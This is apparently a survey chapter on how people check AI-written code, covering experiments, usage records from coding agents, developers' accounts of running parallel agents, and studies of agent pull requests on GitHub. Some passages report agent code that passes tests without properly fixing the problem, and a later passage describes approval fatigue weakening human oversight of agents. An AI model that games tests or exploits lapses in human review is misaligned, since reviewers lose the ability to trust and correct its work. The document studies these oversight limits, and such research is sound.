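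Checking code loses most of its advantage over writing it when nobody has stated the requirement. The agent that worked on MenuGen made a bad assumption about email addresses, and a test could have caught it only if someone had thought of the rule it broke. Without such a test, a reviewer has to work out what the program should do, which is much of the work of writing it, and then understand the agent's approach.

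## Controlled experiments on checking AI-written code

The most important quantities in the theory of fan-out are how long people take to check AI-written code and how many faults they miss. Researchers have tried to measure both by giving programmers similar tasks with and without AI, or by planting faults in code and asking people to find them. The best-known of these experiments found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

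### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run at METR, which evaluates AI models' capabilities. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, mostly of two hours or less, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

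Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues also recorded the developers' screens and labeled what they were doing, in steps of about 10 seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output, reviewed it, or did nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup and 5 of waiting, so reviewing was too small a share to explain the whole 19-minute delay.

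Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, so much of this reviewing was of code they then rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the changes away and writing the code by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it.

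There was moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on tasks they already knew well. One developer said the model didn't know that a particular line had to stay for backward compatibility in an unusual case. The agents that kept undoing Karpathy's design for nanochat lacked the same kind of knowledge.

The 19% figure is out of date, because it describes 16 developers using models that have long since been surpassed, on code they knew better than almost anyone. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work.

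### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most.

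More developers than in the first trial were unwilling to do half their work without AI, at least when the pay was $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the later trial. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

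Agents also made it hard to time the work. Developers often switched to an unrelated task while an agent was busy, and some struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Timing tasks one by one can also miss the main benefit of parallel agents, which is that their runs overlap.

In its progress report for the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. By May it had turned to surveys, which METR (2026) calls "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, a caution that the first trial supports.

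### Passing the tests, failing the review

In the worked example of fan-out, a developer who relied on good tests could keep three agents busy instead of barely more than one. A March study by METR (2026) gives some idea of how much such tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests.

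METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 agent-written pull requests (PRs), nearly all of which had passed the tests. Five models wrote the PRs, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each PR. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the PRs that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

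To estimate that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore scored every model relative to 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test pass rates.

Some of the rejected PRs were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem. The failures became less serious as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more PRs from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality.

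Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected change. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and models released since probably do better. But the maintainers were reading small changes, since the human solutions altered only about 17 lines on average. A developer who trusts the tests on a much larger diff has more places to miss the same kinds of fault.

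### Judging a check instead of the code

When an agent writes both the code and its tests, someone still has to decide whether the tests check for the right behavior. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, with every function paired with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, in this case about the function's result.

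The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about chance level. They were equally confident in both cases, at around 4 out of 5.

In one of the paper's examples, an assertion contains an error that is easy to miss. The function it checks should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. To avoid comparing a number with itself, the assertion skips all pairs of equal values, so it overlooks separate entries with the same value, which are as close as two numbers can be. In a follow-up think-aloud study, 10 developers often compared the parts of an assertion directly with the function's documentation, which may explain why they missed some logical errors.

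Suppose 10 out of 100 assertions are wrong. Reviewers with the success rates in this experiment would accept about 5 of the wrong ones and reject about 23 of the 90 correct ones. Errors would make up 7% of the accepted assertions, compared with 10% without review, which is a small gain for reading all 100.

Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, but left people more confident than they were with no explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and current ones probably write fewer wrong assertions. However, the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people who see fewer errors may check less carefully.

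Early experiments on security had already found overconfidence. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarizes one by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 people took part and those who used an early OpenAI code model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. Similar experiments gave mixed results. One with 58 people found only marginal differences, and in another with 25, GitHub Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

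These findings come from models that are now outdated. Another experiment in the same summary depends less on the model, because the researchers set up ChatGPT to give bad advice. It recommended MD5, a hashing method that is no longer secure, and the 76 participants relied too much on its advice despite warnings.

### Does it matter who reviewers think wrote the code?

Reviewers might compensate for such errors by reading more carefully when they know that a model wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organizations, who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but labels on some passages named an invented AI tool and gave the prompt it had supposedly received.

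Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The difference was negligible for simple passages but reached 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. Their eyes jumped as far between points with the label as without it, which suggests that they did not read in finer detail. Yet many said afterwards that they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

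Some participants judged the same code differently depending on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A game developer said that strangely complex code would probably have a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but would simply look strange if an AI did. Fourteen participants used the prompt to check that the code did what was asked or to understand its purpose. Including the agent's instructions in its PR could therefore give reviewers something to check the code against.

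In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code for *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared to be junior or senior and whether the author appeared to have used AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings of the code or of the author's competence. However, the engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

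An earlier study at a large Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Butler and colleagues point out that this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, while nearly 98% of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code. The prejudice may therefore fade as more reviewers use the tools. But the researchers could not tell how many participants noticed the label. The label also always named a person who had used AI as an aid, so the result may not hold for code from an unattended run.

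The two experiments are compatible, because reviewers can look longer at AI-written code and still give it the same ratings. Neither experiment measured whether reviewers caught more of its faults.

### Understanding the code after AI has written it

People may also review code less well if they have learned less about how it works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

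Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that participants with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The assistant saved them about two minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more. GPT-4o is an old model, but it could solve both tasks, so a better model might not have changed the result much.

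The scores also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may already have been keener or better programmers. Still, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their later test scores, the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's main result. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate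 text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether people understood the code they had just produced, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and produced another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors, such as a plus swapped for a minus, in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen. They had not told participants about this second part in advance, so that nobody would study the code more than usual.

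On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with a chat model, and finished the search 20% faster. Comprehension fell significantly among those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task. The model saved participants significant programming time, but some would have to spend part of that time later understanding the code.

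A coding agent leaves people even less to do than a chat assistant does. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower than those who used a chatbot on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

Other small experiments found no such loss. One with 21 people, also described by Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another, 15 people worked on an existing code base, and GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding. Those who frequently checked its work understood the code base better. This fits Karpathy's advice to work in small steps, although people who understand a code base well may find it easier to check Copilot's work often.

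*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then developed the resulting code further without AI. The second group did not find code from AI users systematically easier or harder to change. They were new to the code in either case, but in a real team they could have asked the original developer, who might know less about code that an AI had written.

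### From short tasks to review at work

Experiments like these can show that a label or an explanation changes how people judge code, but they are a poor guide to how many faults a company's reviewers miss. Volunteers have less reason to be careful, since no product will fail if they overlook something. At Microsoft, some participants left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until Butler and colleagues made at least one comment compulsory. Reviewers at work also tend to know the project, which should help them find faults.

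In other ways, the laboratory makes checking easier. Kaufman and colleagues limited each participant to ten examples because attention had faded beyond that number in a small pilot. Half of the assertions in the study were incorrect, so participants met errors often. A reviewer at work may read many changes in a row without finding a serious fault, which makes it harder to stay alert.

None of these experiments tested the same reviewers on both small and large diffs. Most of the material was a single function or a file of fewer than a hundred lines, much shorter than the thousand-line diffs Karpathy complained about. The experiments therefore don't show how quickly accuracy falls as diffs grow, or whether splitting a large change into smaller pieces would restore it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and automation bias among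 people who review AI-written pull requests.

Companies can avoid some problems of laboratory studies by running experiments during ordinary work. Meta did so in late 2024 with a tool that wrote a fix in response to a reviewer's comment. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who could see these fixes spent 5.5% longer reviewing each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fix too. Meta then collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens, leaving the code's author to deal with them, and the extra reviewing time disappeared.

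## Usage records and first-hand accounts of supervising several agents

Experiments on checking AI-written code mostly give volunteers short tasks, whereas the companies that make coding agents have records of people doing their own work. These records show when an agent starts and stops, which actions the user approves and how many agents run at once, but not how anyone checks the code. The best evidence on that comes from developers who have written about supervising several agents.

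### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed runs in Claude Code from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

This growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it came partly from users trusting the agent more and setting it harder tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have set shorter tasks.

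Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code records from companies, found a median run length of one minute, with one run in a thousand lasting more than 94 minutes. That threshold rose above 150 minutes when people first tried Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, then settled near 90, no higher than with the previous model. A long run is weak evidence that an agent did a lot of work, because some of this time is spent waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because a set of automatic checks was slow to finish, and another repeated a scheduled job every ten minutes without producing anything.

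Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Both can rise because a user who stops approving each step can no longer refuse a bad one before it happens, and instead has to notice the problem and interrupt the agent. Users who approve each step seldom need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context.

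Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but the rates of auto-approval and interruption are separate averages, and the people who turned approvals off may not be the ones who interrupted. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Only people who liked the tool enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions, so the comparison may be a poor guide to how any one person changes.

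On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Across all tasks, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People supervising several agents rely on each one to stop when it is unsure, because they can't watch them all. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

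### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the commands. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. Finding out whether users would refuse a harmful command requires showing them one.

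In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

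The classifier in auto mode, which reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so asking them as well would have raised the total to 943.

The testers had less to lose than developers do, because the code and the computers weren't theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that people could safely do without prompts. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Still, developers would have to be several times more attentive on real projects before the prompt became a dependable check. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, which is plenty of time to become fatigued.

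Users reject plans more often than permission prompts, turning down 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan usually comes up once in a task and concerns the approach, which the developer is likely to have an opinion about. Permission prompts can come up dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for routine commands. Some rejected plans probably needed only a small revision, but the difference in rejection rates suggests that people's attention is better used on a few large decisions than on many small ones.

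When auto mode became the default in August 2026, it added a check for the many users who were already bypassing approval prompts. Before then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and almost all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

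Permission prompts make it especially hard to run agents in parallel, because each agent stops at a prompt until its user responds. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he usually opens three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. He goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him. Anthropic picked Kai as a satisfied customer, so he may not be typical.

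### How many agents people run at once

Johnston and colleagues counted Codex agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate conversations and their runs overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In the week before June 11, 2026, 67% of users with business accounts and 64% of those with personal accounts never had two agents running at once. Most of the others never had more than two. Within OpenAI, only 11% of users ran just one agent at a time, and 29% had five or more running at once at some point.

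The median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of only 2.5 hours on June 11, even though staff have no limits on how much they use Codex and know its models well. The heaviest 1% of users ran agents for about 71 hours a day or more, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), published nine days earlier, gives a much higher figure for Codex users in general. It reports that roughly half had more than one task running at some point during the day, up from less than a third in mid-April. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, since anyone who runs two agents on one day also counts as having done so that week. People who use Codex on a given day may be heavier users than those who open it once a week, and OpenAI may have counted briefer overlaps. The lower figures are safer to use because Johnston and colleagues explain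 how they counted. The practice was spreading quickly that spring, so both sets of figures are probably out of date.

The peak number of agents a person runs at once also overstates how much work happens in parallel. In the Claude Code records that Jellyfish Research analyzed, several agents were running at the same time during only 6.1% of active time. Even people who had run four or more at once spent over 80% of their active time with only one running.

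METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found a similar gap among seven of its technical staff in January. The heaviest user often had more than ten terminal windows open, but he averaged 2.3 agents at a time while working with them, not counting helpers that the agents started. His colleagues averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. The heaviest user wrote detailed plans with instructions for checking the result, and an agent then sometimes worked alone for one to three hours or more while he started others.

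METR estimated that the tasks one Claude Code user did while running agents in parallel would have taken an experienced engineer without AI almost 12 times as long. The estimates for his colleagues ranged from two to six times. METR treats these figures as rough upper limits on the real gain, partly because people give agents jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. He also used Claude Code for an average of 11 hours a day, so his results may be due as much to long hours and enthusiasm as to parallel agents.

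None of these records show whether anyone read the code. Jellyfish Research put 83% of the longest runs in its "low supervision" group, where the user was active at most 30% of the time. But a run ends when the user types something, so a long run has low supervision almost by definition. Claude Code's records also don't distinguish a developer who spends an hour reading a diff on GitHub from one who is away from the computer.

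The amount of code gives some reason for concern. Long runs with low supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines each. Reading that much would take about 30 hours at the 400 lines an hour used in the worked example of fan-out. A few very large runs may have inflated the average, and some of the code, such as files that another program generates, may not have needed reading. The Codex paper has a similar gap. The Next Web points out that it has no data on whether the move to agents improved the quality of the work, and that extra time spent checking could cancel out the gain in speed.

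### Choosing tasks and writing them down

Developers' own accounts explain how they try to keep that checking manageable. In Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the starting point is doubt, since one agent already produced code faster than he could review it. He still reviews only one significant change at a time. What he runs alongside it is work that needs little review, and he describes four kinds:

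- **Research.** An agent builds a rough prototype to find out whether two libraries work together, and Willison doesn't keep the code.
- **Questions about existing code.** An agent traces, for example, where a web application sets and reads its login cookies.
- **Small maintenance.** An agent gets rid of a warning that appears whenever the tests run.
- **Work he has specified in detail.** He has already chosen the approach, so he only has to confirm that the agent followed it.

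The first two kinds produce no code to merge. Willison also gives agents hard tasks just to see which files they change and where they get stuck, with no intention of keeping the results, a technique he borrowed from the programmer Josh Bleecher Snyder.

Repetitive work suits parallel agents too. In November 2025 Willison had six terminals open, each running the same long instruction on a different plugin for Datasette, his data-publishing software. Six diffs produced from the same instruction take less effort to review than six unrelated ones, because the reviewer knows what each should contain.

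Other tasks need a written brief before the agent starts. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, recommends stating the desired outcome, the relevant part of the code, the constraints, what the agent should leave alone, and how both sides will know the work is done. He also tells agents to stop and report after 15 minutes without real progress, and to hand over a summary of their changes, test results and any remaining risks when they finish. A brief takes time to write but saves time in review. Willison finds unexpected code tiring to review because he first has to work out what it is for and whether the project needs it.

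Osmani sorts tasks by how much judgment they need. He hands routine changes, documentation and tests entirely to agents. If a task involves code that other parts of the program depend on, or converts data from one format to another, he checks the work at intermediate points. He himself decides on architecture, security and what to build, though an agent may explore the options.

Willison sorts tasks by a different risk, the damage an agent could do while it runs. He turns off approvals on his own computer only when he is confident that no hostile instructions can reach the agent. He gives riskier tasks to an agent on a remote machine, where the worst likely outcome is a leak of his source code, most of which is public. An agent on an isolated machine can't delete its user's files, but it can still write a security hole into the product.

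### Giving each agent its own copy

Two agents that work in the same folder can overwrite each other's edits. One agent's tests may also fail because of the other's half-finished change, and the first agent may then try to fix code it didn't break. Most people who run parallel agents therefore give each one its own copy of the folder.

Git, the program that most projects use to track changes, has a feature for this called a worktree, which is an extra folder that holds a different branch of the same project. Five agents can work on five branches at once, and the folders share a single history. Willison preferred to download a fresh copy of the project for each agent. Cloud agents usually do this automatically. According to Software Mansion's *Going 10x*, they also get their own computing power, so they don't tie up the developer's laptop.

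Separate copies of the code postpone conflicts but do not prevent them. If two agents rewrite the same function in different folders, the conflict appears when the developer tries to merge their branches. Osmani's rule is one pull request per agent, and he divides the work again if two agents are likely to need the same files. When several tasks depend on the same code, a person leads the work on that code first, and the agents then build on it.

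People also lose track of the copies. In February 2026 Willison couldn't find a feature he had built the day before. He had been working in a temporary folder, and a crash had wiped the code. Claude Code rebuilt the feature from its saved record of the session.

Peter Steinberger, a programmer whom Willison quotes, ran three to eight agents in October 2025, most of them in the same folder rather than in separate copies. He had tried worktrees and pull requests but went back to one folder because it was faster.

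### Setting aside time for review

In April 2026 Osmani described how he plans a session around review. He sets the session's length before starting any agents and gives each agent a task small enough to finish in that time. In a two-hour session with three agents, he wants to be able to review each result within 30 minutes, or all three within an hour and a half. If a task would take longer to review, he splits it or runs fewer agents.

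Osmani says that six agents he half watches produce more code than three whose work he reviews well, but he can merge more code from the three without going over it again. He advises starting with one agent fewer than feels right and stopping when confidence in the accepted code begins to drop. A developer who has passed that point may not notice, because accepting everything feels productive.

This is one person's impression, and Osmani doesn't give counts of faults or merged changes. But his practice seems to have moved toward his advice. In January he ran four or five agents in the background and guided another three to five sessions himself. By April his usual limit was three or four.

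Some people run many more. Osmani reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, kept five sessions open in terminals and five to ten in a browser. Cherny's code goes through an unusual number of automatic checks. In a September post that Willison reproduces, Cherny argued that code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code, and listed Anthropic's measures, including end-to-end tests, automated code and security reviews, and fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs to make it fail). A developer at a smaller company who ran as many sessions without these checks would have far less protection.

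These writers are also a skewed sample. Someone who tries four agents for a week, finds it exhausting and goes back to one has little reason to write a post about it. Osmani comes closest to describing that experience when he quotes Willison, who says that running four agents in parallel wears him out by 11 in the morning. If even people who recommend the practice find it this tiring, many others have probably given up on it.

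### From two agents to a dozen

Rémy Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, which sells tools for managing pull requests, published a post in March 2026 explaining why he never ran more than two agents. Each one kept needing an answer, an approval or a correction, and stopped when he looked away. By June he was running about a dozen, he reports in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026).

The agents now need him less during a run. He states the goal at the start and uses auto mode, and most tasks then reach a finished branch without his help. For small tasks he pastes in a standard instruction that names the issue and tells the agent to work in its own worktree and push the result. If a task is poorly specified, he agrees on a plan with the agent before it writes any code.

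He also realized that knowing which agent needed him was a separate task from finding an old session when a reviewer's comments arrived, sometimes days later. Claude Code now shows on a single screen which agents need him. To find old sessions, he had spent hours searching through folders and some forty terminal tabs. He now names his sessions and keeps each one until its code is merged and running in the product, so that the agent that wrote the code can also handle the comments.

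Many of the agents in a dozen sessions have finished and are only waiting for a reviewer, so fewer than a dozen are working. Duthu says that more than two agents almost never need him within the same five minutes, and that two interruptions at once are as hard to handle as they were in March. His old limit may still apply to the number of agents he can deal with at one time.

Duthu now checks the work at the end of a run instead of in the middle. A pull request stays marked as a draft while Copilot, which runs on a different model, reads the diff. He also starts new agents that haven't seen the original session, so that the agent that wrote the code isn't the only one judging it. He reviews the result himself, and then a colleague does. For simple changes, the team is moving toward what he calls reviewing the intent. The colleague reads the issue and the test, confirms that the diff does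 what the issue asked, and trusts Duthu for the rest.

In three weeks he closed about 30 issues this way, or about two per working day. Many were chores that had sat untouched for a month. A handful needed a second attempt, and he would have written a couple of them differently by hand.

Duthu admits that his output took him less work partly because his colleagues had more work reviewing it. The fan-out formula leaves this out because it counts only the minutes of the person who runs the agents. He also wonders whether the team had been right to leave some of those chores undone, in which case he used reviewers' time on work that wasn't worth doing. On balance he thinks the team got faster, because its members now have more time for review.

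In July Mergify described a morning when agents opened pull requests faster than its system could automatically test them one at a time. The company responded by testing them in larger groups whenever the queue got long.

Duthu calls intent review a bet, because a colleague who trusts the wrong change will approve it without noticing. He says he can't yet prove that his reviewing agents catch what a careful person would. In June he told readers to ask him again in three months, but his posts on the company's blog up to late October were about databases and caching instead.

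## Public repositories: who reviews agent-written pull requests

Duthu's dozen agents gave his colleagues more to review. Usage records from a coding agent don't include this review work, but public GitHub projects record some of it. Anyone can see who commented on a pull request, who approved it and how long it stayed open, so researchers can compare agent-written pull requests with human-written ones.

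### How researchers find agent-written pull requests

Most of these studies use the dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan describe in *AIDev* (2026). It holds 932,791 PRs that five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) produced before August 2025 in 116,211 GitHub repositories. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 PRs from 2,807 better-known repositories, each with more than 100 stars. For this subset, AIDev also includes the comments, approvals, changed lines and timeline of each PR.

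Copilot and Devin are easy to spot because they open pull requests from their own accounts. Codex and Claude Code use the developer's account, so researchers look for other marks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) lists several, including a branch name that starts with "codex/" or "claude/" and a line in the description such as "Generated with Claude Code". If a developer removes these marks, or copies an agent's code into their own branch, the pull request appears in the data as human-written.

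*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) attributes 21,799 of the 33,596 PRs in the subset to Codex and only 459 to Claude Code, so AIDev mostly describes Codex in its first months, running on models that OpenAI has since replaced. The "human" PRs also contain some undetected agent work, which makes human and agent PRs look more alike than they are. This problem has probably grown. Robbes, Matricon and Degueule estimated in *Agentic Much?* (2026) that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects already used coding agents, and *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found agents everywhere in a sample of new projects, even though its detection methods missed much of their activity.

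### Agents reviewing agents

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people left a visible comment on only 16% of the pull requests in the AIDev subset. Another 23% had comments only from agents, and 61% had no recorded review.

The 61% figure partly reflects which projects used agents most. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories where they also had human-written PRs, the share of agent-written PRs without a review fell to 29%, slightly below the share for human-written ones:

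| Who wrote the code | PRs | Reviewed | Of those reviewed: by agents only | By people only | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 9,616 | 71% | 58% | 8% | 34% |
| Person | 5,574 | 65% | 53% | 25% | 22% |

People joined the discussion on about 30% of the agent-written PRs and 31% of the human-written ones, but human-only discussion was much less common on the agent-written PRs.

About 26% of human comments on agent-written PRs were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error or bring the branch up to date, compared with under 2% on human-written PRs. Most of the other comments were classed as human review, a category that includes both detailed criticism and brief replies such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds but gave up because the people sorting the comments often disagreed.

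A reviewer has to find a fault before telling the agent to fix it, so an instruction can follow from careful reading. This makes the number of instructions weak evidence that people examined the code less. It is better evidence that researchers can no longer measure scrutiny by counting human comments.

Comments from agents are also hard to interpret, because the commenting agent may have written the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 conversations that an AI reviewer had started about agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was commenting on its own work.

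Duma and colleagues stress that maintainers, the people who run a project, may read a change without leaving a comment. Their count may also miss some recorded reviews. They analyzed 39,122 comments on the full subset, which is exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. Separate tables hold another 19,450 comments on specific lines and 28,875 review verdicts, such as approvals. If the analysis left these out, some of the "unreviewed" PRs had a formal approval.

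### Whether the person who ran the agent counts

By contrast, *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) reports that one person both reviewed the work and committed code to it in about 79% of 25,264 agent-written PRs from May to July 2025. (The paper's count of 19,488 PRs comes to 77%.) Another 10% had one reviewer and no human commits.

This study and the one by Duma and colleagues both draw on AIDev, yet this one finds a reviewer for most PRs and theirs finds no review for most. The likely explanation is that Raida also identified participants from records of who merged or closed each PR, whereas Duma and colleagues required a comment. Some of the commits attributed to humans may also be the agent's, since Codex works under the developer's name. The 79% is therefore better read as the share of PRs that one person handled from start to finish than as the share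 that one person read closely.

Many of these people may have had nobody else to ask for a review. Small projects, with up to five contributors, relied most heavily on one person. But relying on one person was also the most common pattern in projects with 16 or more contributors, where a second reviewer should have been easier to find.

The largest comparison of this kind is in the appendix to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mainly about what practitioners write online, but its research began with the full history of 2,860 repositories, covering more than 2.5 million PRs up to February 2026. Each repository had both agent-written and human-written PRs. The table breaks down the average project's merged PRs according to which people took part in the review.

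| People in the review | Agent-written PRs | Human-written PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on who counts as its author. If the person who ran the agent is the author, someone else took part in 25% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agent-written pull requests rises to 66%.

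Agarwal and colleagues regard both definitions as defensible, and the better choice depends on what the review is for. A developer who carefully reads the code they asked an agent to write may find faults much as a colleague would, but nobody else learns how the code works or takes responsibility for it. GitHub's approval rule follows the stricter definition, so an approval from the person who requested the work does not count.

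### More reviews, with less discussion

In mid-2025, people merged more than half of agent-written PRs without any recorded human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written PRs. These rates, from Agarwal and colleagues, pool all PRs, so projects with many PRs count for more than they do in the table.

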